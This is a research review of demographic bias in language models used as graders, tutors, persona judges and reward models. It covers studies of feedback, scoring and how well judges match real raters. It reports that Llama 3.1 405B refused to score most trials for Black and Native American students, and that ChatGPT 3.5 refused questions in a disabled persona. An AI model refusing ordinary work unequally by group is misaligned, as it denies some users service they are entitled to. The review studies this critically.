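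Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose in more than 90% of trials for students labelled "black" or "native american", and in less than 20% for every other label. The researchers dropped the refusals, so Llama's results for those two labels come from fewer than a tenth of the trials. In a real grading system, scoring answers for White users but refusing to score them for Black users would itself be a fault, and averaging only the returned scores would hide it.

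The researchers also told each model that it was the student and should pick the best explanation for itself. GPT-4o's choices followed much the same pattern as before, while other models varied somewhat for religion, income and national origin. This suggests that how the student is described affects the choice more than whether the model is choosing for itself or for someone else.

No student said which explanation suited them, so the study can't subtract real differences between groups from the differences in the models' results. This hardly matters for sex, because there is no obvious reason why women should need easier texts about meteors, but it might matter for income, since richer students have often had better schooling. The prompt also left the models little choice but to guess a student's ability from the label, which was the only information they had.

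### Newer models in the same test

The models in that study date from 2024. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a set of fairness tests covering nine fields, repeated the choice of explanations with eight other models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini. It used 928 items with five levels each and six descriptions, which combined male or female with Western, Arab or Asian. Here are the mean absolute bias scores for the five larger models.

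| Model | Gender, as teacher | Region, as teacher | Gender, as student | Region, as student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| o4-mini | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The gender and regional bias scores trade off because of how they are normalized. GPT-4.1-mini looks almost free of gender bias as a teacher and heavily biased as a student, while its regional score is higher as a teacher than as a student. Mekky and colleagues divided by each model's overall spread, and the published values are consistent with this being the spread among the model's six average levels. Dividing by that spread gives every model the same total, so any variation that gender doesn't explain must appear under region or under particular combinations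 of the two.

Even a model that ignored the labels would therefore get sizeable scores. If the six averages differed only by chance, the expected scores would be about 0.38 for gender and 0.53 for region. The actual averages across all eight models were 0.40 for gender and 0.65 for region in the teacher role, and 0.46 and 0.71 in the student role. The gender scores look much like noise, but the regional scores are somewhat higher than expected by chance, so region may have a real effect of unknown size.

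The direction of the bias in *HALF* is also unknown. The paper interprets a positive "mean directional bias" as a sign that Western male students got easier material, but it calculates this number by subtracting the lowest value from the highest, so the result can't be negative. It also concludes that reasoning models do worse in education, mainly because o4-mini scored badly on this test, but scores of this kind can't support such a ranking. To learn whether newer models still pick easier explanations for women, someone would have to publish the average levels before normalization.

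*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5-mini, and four open-weight ones, which wrote answers rather than choosing them. Each model tutored the same simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In the main experiment, only the tutor received the label, in a sentence such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." Another model then scored each of the tutor's turns on five criteria, such as whether the tutor spotted the student's mistake and whether it gave away the answer.

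Labels for first language and immigration made more difference than labels for gender or income. The largest effects were in physics, where first-language labels had an effect of 0.28 with a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.21 with GPT-5-mini. On this scale, 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means every difference favors the same group. The researchers averaged the effects without their signs, so the figures don't show which students got better tutoring. Pairs with identical scores don't count towards either side, so a small number of dialogues can produce a large effect.

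The evidence on newer models is limited. Labels still affect how they teach, and probably which explanations they choose, but neither study measured whether they prefer simpler answers for the groups that stereotypes would suggest.

### A label beside other facts

Real profiles usually contain more than a label, and a fact such as forty years of beekeeping might weaken the effect of "left school at 16". *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar possibility. The models in that study judged students rather than answers, so the results are evidence about how labels and facts combine, but only indirectly about grading.

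Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, played a school counsellor and answered multiple-choice questions about a student's prospects, effort or behaviour, with each answer scored from 1 to 4. The researchers wrote 900 short case descriptions and inserted either one of 14 group labels or "a student", leaving everything else the same. Some descriptions contained only the label, while others added vague remarks ("hardworking and engaged in class") or figures such as grades and attendance.

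The results are plain differences from the unlabelled student, which makes them much easier to interpret. When the models predicted a student's path after school from the label alone, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 points above, a gap of 0.98 points.

Concrete figures shrank the gaps. The average difference across all groups, ignoring direction, was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with figures. For the socioeconomic labels, it fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. Some of the remaining difference is probably noise.

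This gives some hope that a judge would take the forty years of beekeeping into account. But a grade average is almost a direct answer to the counsellor's question, whereas most facts in a user's profile have little to do with what the user is asking. The beekeeping would help a judge choose an explanation of swarming, but not an explanation of pensions.

More detail didn't always narrow the gap between labelled and unlabelled students. DeepSeek's reasoning model still rated the labelled student about 0.29 higher when the description included average grades and attendance. The detail also reversed the gap when the models judged whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort or from circumstances. With vaguely positive descriptions, they attributed working-class students' difficulties to lack of effort more than the unlabelled student's (a difference of 0.23). With average grades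 and attendance, they attributed working-class students' difficulties more to circumstances (a difference of 0.29).

The models also differed a lot. GPT-5.2 showed the least bias, with no statistically significant overall difference for 13 of the 14 labels. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest difference between students described as rich and poor. Both models are recent, so a finding about one judge is weak evidence about another, even when both are new.

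### Comments on identical essays

When a model assesses a student's own work, it can read that work, so it has much less reason to rely on a label. *Marked Pedagogies*, by Tan, Phalen and Demszky, shows how much a label can still matter. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3) acted as English teachers and commented on 600 essays to help the students revise. Half of the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. The researchers compared the comments for, for example, a student described as Black with those for a student described as White or one with no label.

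The researchers compared the comments word by word, dividing the odds of each word appearing in comments for one kind of student by the odds for the other. Rare words can produce extreme ratios by chance, so the method pulls their ratios towards even. They kept words that occurred at least 30 times and whose ratio was too far from even to be likely by chance. Then they removed words that only reflected the essay topic, and listed the 20 most distinctive words that appeared for more than one model.

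For English learners, the list included "spelling", "verb", "tense" and "apostrophe", while words such as "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" became rarer. An English-learner label partly indicates that a student needs help with the language, so some extra attention to grammar may be welcome. But the unlabelled student's essay had the same spelling mistakes. To change the feedback in this way, a teacher would have to decide that those mistakes mattered more for the English learner and that the argument mattered less.

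Comments on essays attributed to Black students contained more words like "great", "excellent" and "powerful", and fewer like "unclear", "evidence" and "grammar", than comments on the same essays attributed to White students. Tan and colleagues read this as more praise and less useful criticism. Some comments also changed the subject. One student was advised to consider how community service could empower "young Black leaders", though the essay and the assignment were the same for everyone. A student described as Asian was told that capitalizing "I" would "show self-respect and attention to detail".

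The researchers measured the strength of each pattern as the share of words in a set of comments that came from the relevant 20-word list.

| Label | Share without a label | Increase with the label, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 |
| English learner | 4.9% | 3.8 |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 |

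Calling the student Black nearly tripled the share of words from the "Black" list, but that share started very low, so about 97% of the words still came from elsewhere. Calling the student White also raised the share from the "Black" list, by about a third, so mentioning any race seems to prompt some of this language. The change for "female" was small.

These figures probably overstate the effect a little, because the researchers picked the 20 words for being common in comments with the label, then measured their frequency in the same comments. The lists for race and gender also depended on the assignment. Only 24 to 38% of the top words were the same for the two essay topics, compared with 63 to 72% for labels about learning needs and motivation, though many of the words that differed were near-synonyms.

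When the prompt gave the student a name such as Lakisha or Juan instead of a label, comments shifted in similar directions, but the effects were much weaker and less consistent. The word lists for the name test came from other comments, so the comparison with labels is not quite even, though that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Zhao's team also found that names affected GPT-5-mini less than labels did. But one of their smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, treated labelled students almost alike and reacted strongly to names in physics. A model could therefore pass an audit that uses only one kind of cue but fail with another.

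The experiment suggests a good hypothesis about grading answers but doesn't test it. A model acting as a judge might prefer a warm, vague comment on an essay to a blunt, specific one when told that the student is Black. This would be easy to test because the comments already exist. Researchers could show a judge two comments on the same essay, one written for a Black student and one for a White student, and change only the student's stated race.

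### Teachers who praise more and expect less

Tan and colleagues connect their results to a similar habit in people. Teachers tend to give minority students more praise and less criticism than White students for equivalent work, which psychologists call the positive feedback bias. In a 2012 experiment by Harber and colleagues, 113 White teachers commented on a poorly written essay that supposedly came from a Black, Latino or White student. They were kinder when they thought the student was Latino, but when they thought the student was Black, they were kinder only if they had little support from colleagues and school administrators.

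Croft and Schmader, also in 2012, linked the missing criticism to evaluators' fear of appearing racist. A language model has no reputation to protect, but it may have picked up the habit from human writing, or developers may have trained it to be careful around race. The word counts don't show which. Adamczyk's team saw a related pattern when descriptions were vaguely negative and contained no figures. Models rated almost every labelled group above the unlabelled student, in some cases by more than half a point, and the team suspected overcorrection in training.

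The models only partly match human teachers. In Harber's experiment, Latino students got gentler comments. When models were told that the student was Hispanic, they wrote more about vocabulary and correct English, which is not gentler feedback.

Praise can also accompany low expectations. Adamczyk and colleagues cite a body of research in which teachers expect less of poor and minority students than of other students with equal achievement. A mediocre essay will impress a teacher who expects little. Schuster, Narciss and Bilz aptly titled their 2021 study of teachers' grading "Well done (for someone of your gender)!"

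Lower expectations of a student's work need not distort a grader's choice between answers written for that student. If a grader is equally generous to every answer for a poor user, their tailoring preference stays the same, as it would under a flat penalty. It changes only if the grader also believes that poor users need simpler answers. The human experiments provide good evidence that evaluators adjust their tone to a student's race, but they didn't test for that belief.

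### Scores on identical essays

Several studies have models score student work. Warr's test of ChatGPT 3.5 found lower scores for students described as coming from poor backgrounds and weak schools. Scores rose when the prompt stated the student's race, but they did not differ significantly between Black and White students. Without a prompt that omitted race, the test would have missed this rise. It would also have missed the lower scores for weak schools if it had varied only the stated race.

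*Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) describes a different kind of grader, a small, old language model called DistilBERT that researchers can train to predict human raters' scores. One version read only the essay, and another also read the student's demographic details.

| Students | Human raters' average | Model, essay only | Model, with details |
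|---|---|---|---|
| With an identified disability | 2.36 | 2.56 | 2.76 |
| Without one | 3.03 | 3.13 | 3.26 |

Adding the details raised the average score by 0.20 for students with a disability and by 0.13 for the others. Disabled students' scores rose even though human raters had given them lower scores, a pattern the model could have learned. The study describes the shift as favoritism towards particular groups, but the disability figures mostly show a general increase in scores. The 0.07 difference between the two increases is small, and training the same model twice can also produce differences.

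A grader that isn't told a student's background may still infer it from the writing. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o scored essays from a collection of over 25,000 without being told who wrote them. It was also asked to guess each writer's gender and first language, and did so with some success, especially for first language. Its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

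The guess that a writer is non-native may not have caused the scoring errors. Essays with the most non-native features are the easiest to identify and may also be the hardest to score, so the writing could explain both the guess and the errors. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* varies the writing style and gives the model no labels, but changing an essay's style changes the work being graded, so a different score may be fair. Stating a label avoids this problem because the essay stays the same.

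Users also reveal things about themselves through spelling, vocabulary or what they choose to mention. A judge that receives no profile may still infer who is asking and favor a simpler answer as a result. The blind condition in grading experiments would then already contain some of the bias, so comparing it with an informed condition would understate the effect of the label. Researchers could check this by rewriting a question in a neutral style and seeing whether the judge's preference between two fixed answers changes.

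## Graders told to judge as a member of a group

A grader told that a 70-year-old woman asked the question has to judge what would serve her. A persona-assigned grader is told to be that woman, so it is in effect predicting what 70-year-old women would choose. Researchers can check that prediction by asking some of them.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) sampled persona prompts from 47 papers and found that they differed both in how they gave the model its role and in how they signalled the group. Some prompts tell the model "you are Black", some stage an interview in which the persona introduces itself, and some ask how a person from the group would rate a text. Models may sometimes treat personas and described users similarly, since GPT-4o chose much the same explanations as the student and as the teacher in the study by Weissburg and colleagues. Persona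 studies also have ratings from the groups themselves, which studies of grading for a described user almost always lack.

### Standing in for missing raters

Evaluators use personas mainly because the right people are hard to recruit. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare chatbot whose users are mostly older women, while the available crowdworkers are younger and better educated than the general population. Raters may also quit when the material is upsetting, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Having a model play the missing raters is cheap and avoids dropout.

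In simulations, the researchers found that averaging persona ratings gave misleading estimates of what the intended raters would say, as did averaging ratings from the wrong people. They propose combining the two. A statistical model learns to predict human ratings, using the persona's rating as one of its clues, and predicts the ratings of the intended group. The researchers then correct the result with the prediction errors among the people who did give ratings, and count those who resemble the intended group more heavily:

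$$\text{estimate} = \text{average predicted rating} + \text{weighted average of (actual} - \text{predicted)}$$

Suppose the predictions for older users average 4.0, but the few older people in the sample rated answers 0.5 lower than predicted. The method then lowers the estimate to 3.5. It works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough, but it still needs some real ratings from people like those missing from the sample. Without them, there is no way to tell that the persona's ratings were half a point too high.

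### What assigned identities did to older models

Early studies of personas examined the answers models wrote, not how they graded. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues gave four models 19 identities, such as "a physically-disabled person" or "a lifelong Republican", and tested them on 24 sets of questions about mathematics, law, medicine and other subjects. These questions have correct answers, so an identity should not affect how a model answers them.

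Being assigned a persona made a large difference to ChatGPT 3.5's performance. When told to answer as a physically disabled person, the model scored 33% lower on average than when told to answer as an able-bodied person. In the disabled role, 58% of its errors were refusals to answer that cited supposed limitations of the persona. Yet when asked directly, the model denied that disability affects mathematical ability. Telling it to avoid stereotypes hardly helped.

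One of the researchers' three instructions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which comes close to asking it to guess the persona's ability. A grader whose instructions don't mention ability might make fewer such guesses.

GPT-4-Turbo showed bias for the smallest share of personas, 42%. Gupta and colleagues counted a persona as affected if its score fell significantly on even one of the 24 sets. Some personas might meet that lenient criterion by chance, but chance can't explain ChatGPT 3.5 losing a third of its score.

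Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, found that a persona could make the model's output up to six times as toxic. Most of the 90 personas were named public figures, such as Muhammad Ali and Steve Jobs, though the paper is often cited as evidence about demographic personas. The highest toxicity scores came from dictators and from roles like "a terrible person", which scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.11 with no persona. The main prompts also asked for something bad about a country, religion or other target. The experiment shows that a role can override a model's usual restraint, but it provides little evidence about a model's stereotypes of women or pensioners.

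Later studies of judging tasks found smaller effects. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) had newer models label hate speech, and even with the best personas they scored about the same as with none (76.7% against 75.2% in one case). *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) had models judge the relevance of search results. Models given personas mostly agreed with the ordinary judge, and did not consistently agree with people more than it did.

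More detailed personas don't solve the problem either. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of up to nine attributes with five small open models. They measured agreement with human raters by a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On toxicity, specifying the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised one model's agreement from 0.276 to 0.323, but on politeness, adding race lowered another model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

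Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks with one to three attributes and falls with all eight. Part of this pattern comes from plotting the best result for each number of attributes. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight attributes but only one way to include them all, so the three-attribute profiles had more chances to produce a high result.

### Twenty-three judges and 971 real raters

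Occhipinti and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of persona-assigned judges with the people they imitate. They used 43,402 ratings that 971 people had given to 7,210 texts, with each rater's gender, age, race and education recorded. The raters had scored tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness, all on five-point scales. The study included no AI answers or users, so it tests how well a judge imitates a group.

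The 23 models had between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Graders in actual use are generally instruction-tuned.

Each judge rated every text first without a profile and then with one of one or two lines, such as "you are 35 to 39 years old". The researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each of the five options, which produced a distribution they could compare with the spread of real ratings from the group.

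They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance (EMD). If each distribution is a row of five piles of earth, the distance is the amount of earth that has to move to turn one row into the other, multiplied by how many steps it moves:

$$\text{EMD}(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big|\sum_{j\le k}p_j-\sum_{j\le k}q_j\Big|$$

Here $p_j$ is the judge's probability for option $j$, and $q_j$ is the share of the group's raters who chose it. For each of the four boundaries between neighbouring options, the formula finds how much earth must cross. The most that the sum can reach is 4, when one distribution sits entirely at one end and the other at the opposite end. The similarity score therefore runs from 0 to 1:

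$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{4}$$

The effect of the profile, $\Delta s$, is the judge's similarity to the group when the judge is given the profile, minus its similarity to the same group when it is not. A negative $\Delta s$ means that telling the judge to answer as a member of the group made it less similar to the group.

One Reddit comment attacks politicians who make laws about women's bodies. Here is how four men and one judge, Llama 70B, rated its offensiveness.

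| | Not at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Judge, told it is a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

From left to right, the men's running totals over the first four options are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The judge's totals with the profile are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99. The gaps are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, so the EMD is 0.35 and $s$ is 0.91. Without the profile, the gaps are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, so the EMD is 0.97 and $s$ is 0.76. The profile raised the similarity by about 0.15.

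Of the four women who rated the same comment, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. When told it was a woman, the judge put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on "very offensive". Its similarity to the women's ratings still rose from 0.64 to 0.67 because its original guess had also been poor, so similarity can improve slightly even when the judge all but rules out an opinion that some of the group hold.

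### Whom the judges resembled without a profile

When given no profile, the judges matched White and college-educated raters best. Instruction-tuned judges were more similar to White raters than to Black raters by 0.047 on average. That gap is roughly what would result from moving a fifth of the probability one step further from Black raters' judgments. The judges matched men and women almost equally well.

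The comparison is somewhat unfair to groups with few raters. If only one Black rater scored a text, the judge has to match a single rating, which is harder than matching a spread of ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues checked this by keeping one random rating per group for each text. Most of the base models' gaps came from the number of raters. The racial gap also shrank in the instruction-tuned judges but remained in all twelve.

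The education result is less stable. The judges were closest to college-educated raters when the researchers pooled the three tasks, but on offensiveness alone, nine of the twelve instruction-tuned judges were closest to people with a high-school education or less.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) found in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* that the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude also have defaults. Without a profile, their offensiveness ratings were further from those of older raters, by about 0.01 points per year of age. If the trend is linear, that is roughly half a point between raters aged 20 and 70. A grader without a profile may already lean towards some groups, which gives evaluators a reason to try personas.

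### Profiles that made the match worse

For instruction-tuned judges, the average effect of a profile was close to zero. Five judges improved, five got worse and two stayed the same. But profiles brought judges slightly closer to White raters and to men, and moved them away from Black and Asian raters and from women.

Among single attributes, the loss was largest for Black raters, at 0.033 over the three tasks. On offensiveness it was 0.074, which is like moving another 30% of the probability one step away from the ratings Black raters gave. On the same task, the loss was 0.035 for Asian raters and for women, and largest for the profile of a Black woman, at 0.087. Minority groups had no such loss on politeness. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles.

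Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the test with an interview in which the model states its own identity ("I am White"). With this wording, personas reduced instruction-tuned judges' match with raters from all sixteen groups. Personas therefore hurt the match with Black raters under both wordings, but helped the match with majority groups only under the original one.

### Telling a stereotype from a real difference

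A poor match doesn't prove that a judge is stereotyping, because the judge may have misjudged the text for reasons unrelated to the group. It helps to compare how far the profile moves the judge's ratings with how far each group's average rating really differs from the average of all raters. These are the figures for offensiveness, with the five-point scale converted to 0–1.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift in instruction-tuned judges |
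|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

If a judge imitated a group accurately, its ratings would shift by as much as the group's real ratings differ from the average. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but judges told to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by about 50% more than the real difference. Women rated the comments almost exactly like everyone else, yet judges told to answer as a woman shifted their ratings by 0.039.

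The result for women is the clearer sign of a stereotype. If the judges merely spread their ratings more widely than people do, that could turn a real difference of 0.052 into 0.080, but the same widening would turn the real difference for women, 0.003, into only about 0.005. The difference in the judges' ratings was 0.039, so they must have expected women to take offence more easily than these women did.

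Overshooting doesn't explain why the match with Black raters got worse, though. If a judge without a profile agrees exactly with the average rater, it scores 0.052 too low for Black raters. Moving up by 0.080 brings it closer, to 0.028 too high. But if the judge starts 0.10 above the average rater, the profile moves it from 0.048 too high to 0.128 too high. With these shifts, the profile worsens the match whenever the judge starts more than about 0.012 above the average rater.

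Instruction-tuned judges already tended to overrate offensiveness, so pushing their ratings up took them further from everyone's. The judges underrated politeness, averaging 0.38 where people averaged 0.58, and profiles improved the match by raising the ratings. However, only 5 of 11 profiles moved the judge in the direction the group actually differed. The change in similarity therefore reflects both a change in the judges' general error and how well they represented the group.

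Comparing two profiles removes the general push, because it affects both. The published averages give these contrasts:

| Contrast | Task | People | Base judges | Instruction-tuned judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| | Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| | Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Woman minus man | Offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
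| | Politeness | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| | Intimacy | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

The judges exaggerated both the gender and racial differences in offensiveness ratings, by 0.046 and 0.036 respectively. On intimacy, instruction-tuned judges got the racial difference nearly right and understated the gender difference. On politeness, they got the racial difference backwards. These results suggest that the judges stereotype who takes offence, but not that they exaggerate group differences in general. The data also come from modest numbers of people, with only 251 rating offensiveness, and many texts had just one Black or Asian rater.

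### Why base models behaved differently

Profiles brought base models closer to every group and improved the overall match for ten of the eleven models. Occhipinti and colleagues infer that instruction-tuning is a likely source of the uneven effect, and their comparison of base and tuned versions of the same model is good evidence for this.

Some of the base models' improvement doesn't reflect knowledge of the groups, because they too overrated offensiveness at first and most profiles lowered their ratings towards people's. The differences between groups are more informative. On offensiveness, the base models' difference between Black and White profiles was 0.075, close to the real 0.070, and they exaggerated the gender difference much less than the tuned models did. On intimacy, the tuned models were closer to the real differences in both comparisons. Instruction-tuning seems to have strengthened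 the models' expectations about groups, which helps when those expectations are true.

The study doesn't identify which part of the tuning caused this effect. Developers train models to avoid offending people, especially minorities, and a model might apply that caution when playing a role by assuming that a Black or female rater would object. That would fit with the effect being concentrated in offensiveness ratings, but nobody has tested it by comparing models tuned with and without this kind of training.

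### Letting the judge reason first

The judges in that study had to answer immediately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, compared prompts that require an immediate answer with one that makes the model reason about how someone with the given background might react to the text. In both versions, the model first estimated how people in general would see the text, then whether the rater would find it more offensive, less offensive or neither.

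Models given only a profile nearly always predicted no difference. When they reasoned about the profile, their predictions matched the groups' real overall tendencies better. One model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would be offended by a post on a historically sensitive topic, although Japanese raters were less easily offended than average. Such successes were rare. When the researchers looked for texts to which a group reacted unusually, the best version beat chance by less than 4 percentage points.

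Across three collections of ratings, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups. A judge whose scores shift sharply when it is told someone's race or gender is therefore likely to be wrong about most individuals, whatever the group's average.

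Profiles helped more with averages over all raters, partly because mentioning a particular person seems to make models predict more disagreement. Without profiles, models predicted near-unanimous agreement that 37% of texts were inoffensive, when the true figure was 17%. With profiles and reasoning, this fell to 26%. A model can improve in this way without accurately predicting the views of the person's group.

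### More accurate on average, and more alike

Profiles can also make a model's answers more accurate while leaving them too typical of the group. Zhong and colleagues had models answer the World Values Survey in place of real respondents, and measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. Adding a profile raised this correlation from 0.336 to 0.605 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.584 to 0.613 for GPT-5.1. But about 81% of GPT-5.1's simulated respondents were closer to the centre of their group than the real people were.

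A group label can lower a model's average error even if the model still treats everyone in the group as the same person. In an invented example, five members of a group answer a question on a ten-point scale with 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Without any information about them, a model predicts 3 for everyone and is off by 3 points on average. Given the group label, it predicts 6 for everyone. Its average error falls to 1.6, but it is now wrong about the person who answered 3.

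Zhong and colleagues call this pull towards the centre stereotyping. That is too harsh in one respect, because when the model has only a group label, the centre of the group is usually the best guess, and even an ideal predictor would make it. Their 50% benchmark comes from comparing how close the person and another random member of the group are to the centre, but a random member would be a bad guess about anyone.

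Two other results are better evidence that something is wrong. Five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, which accurate guessing does not require. Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate when given profiles (from 0.599 to 0.550), while still pulling 69% of people towards the centre.

The researchers also replaced the profile with a conversation in which a simulated user sought advice about a career or investments. The share of people GPT-5.1 pulled towards the centre fell from 81% to 32%, which the researchers take as a sign that conversation preserves individuality. Random errors would also lower this share, because they move answers away from the centre. A real gain in individuality should raise accuracy, but GPT-5.1's accuracy fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 in these tests. The model with the weakest pull when given profiles, Llama 3.1 8B, was also the least accurate.

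Graders told to judge as members of a group can produce a false consensus. A hundred graders given the persona of a 70-year-old woman might all choose the simpler answer because most real 70-year-old women prefer it. An evaluator would be right about the majority but would miss the minority who wanted more detail, and so couldn't tell whether to offer both versions.

### Whose opinions reward models score highly

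Reward models assign scores, so a researcher can find out which opinions they favor without asking them to speak as anyone. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every answer to multiple-choice opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. Elle converted each model's scores into shares, as if they were the results of a poll:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{e^{\text{score of this answer}}}{\text{sum of } e^{\text{score}} \text{ over all answers}}$$

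Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The shares came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The ranking of groups by how well they were matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

This seems to contradict the judges' leaning towards college-educated raters, but one study measured opinions on public questions and the other measured reactions to the tone of a text. The reward models also agreed less about education (0.42) than about age or income. In addition, the conversion from scores to shares depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the scores in the example keeps the answers in the same order but changes the shares to 87%, 12% and 2%. A model whose scores lie close together will produce nearly equal shares, so it will match groups whose members disagree, whichever answer it scores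 highest.

Elle also tested whether the models reward stereotypes. In one set of questions, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model scores possible answers to who planted the bomb. Without further evidence, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Some models tended to favor that answer, while others favored the stereotyped suspect. In a second set, models scored ways of continuing a sentence about a group, and the results were equally mixed.

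Most of Elle's data date from 2024. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models and examined five strong ones closely. The five preferred continuations that went against stereotypes of race and religion, but preferred stereotyped ones for gender and occupation. Averaging these opposite preferences could produce a bias score near zero. Models that scored higher on a standard benchmark were better at avoiding racial stereotypes, but not gender ones. All these tests concern stereotypes stated in the text, so a model could pass them and still score a simplified answer higher when a woman asked the question.

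Elle tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question about identity with its answer filled in. All three had small effects, and most models matched the groups better without steering. On the sentence continuations, steering made two models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely.

Reward models also do poorly at following users' stated preferences. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave them profiles that combined a person's values with their preferred writing styles, and the models often failed to pick the answer that suited both. Without a profile, they favored long, cold and confident answers. Such a model would tend to give a short, warm answer a lower score, even for a user who had asked for one.

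## Graders' guesses compared with what users themselves prefer

Persona studies, such as *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compare a judge's ratings with those of a whole group. In a more direct test, researchers show a grader one user's profile and two answers, ask which answer that user preferred, and check the guess against the user's own choice. Demographic profiles improve these guesses surprisingly little.

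### How little a profile predicts

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early test in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* They gave GPT-4 and three other models a person's profile and two texts, and asked which text matched the person. The texts came from four datasets.

Only PRISM contains AI answers. About 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and scored the replies. The judge saw nine facts about the user (age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion) and had to pick the reply the user had scored higher.

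OpinionQA contains answers to Pew Research Center surveys, and the judge had to predict which of two options a respondent chose. Empathic Conversations contains people's written reactions to distressing news stories, and Personal Reddit contains posts that reveal facts about their writers. For these two datasets, the judge had to work out which of two texts the described person wrote. Here are GPT-4's results.

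| Data | What the judge had to pick | Right, with profile | Right, without profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The AI reply the user scored higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | The respondent's survey answer | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | The reaction the person wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% |
| Personal Reddit | The post the person wrote | 94.6% | – |

Random guessing would score 50% in every row. The Reddit result is high because the judge only has to match a clue in the post to an entry in the profile.

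The judge's 73% accuracy on PRISM owed little to the user's profile. Without any information about the user, the judge still picked the right reply 68.5% of the time, since one reply was often plainly better. (The paper's caption credits this comparison to another model, Command R+, though the with-profile figures are GPT-4's. Either way, the profile added only about 4 points.) When GPT-4 knew only the user's religion, it was right in 723 of 995 cases, or 72.7%, the same share as with all nine facts. Religion seems unlikely to carry all the useful information, so part of the gain may have come from something else, such as the change in the prompt.

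Profile details mattered more for survey answers. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 63% with the full profile to 59% with only religion listed. The full profile in OpinionQA includes political party and ideology, which are directly relevant to many survey questions.

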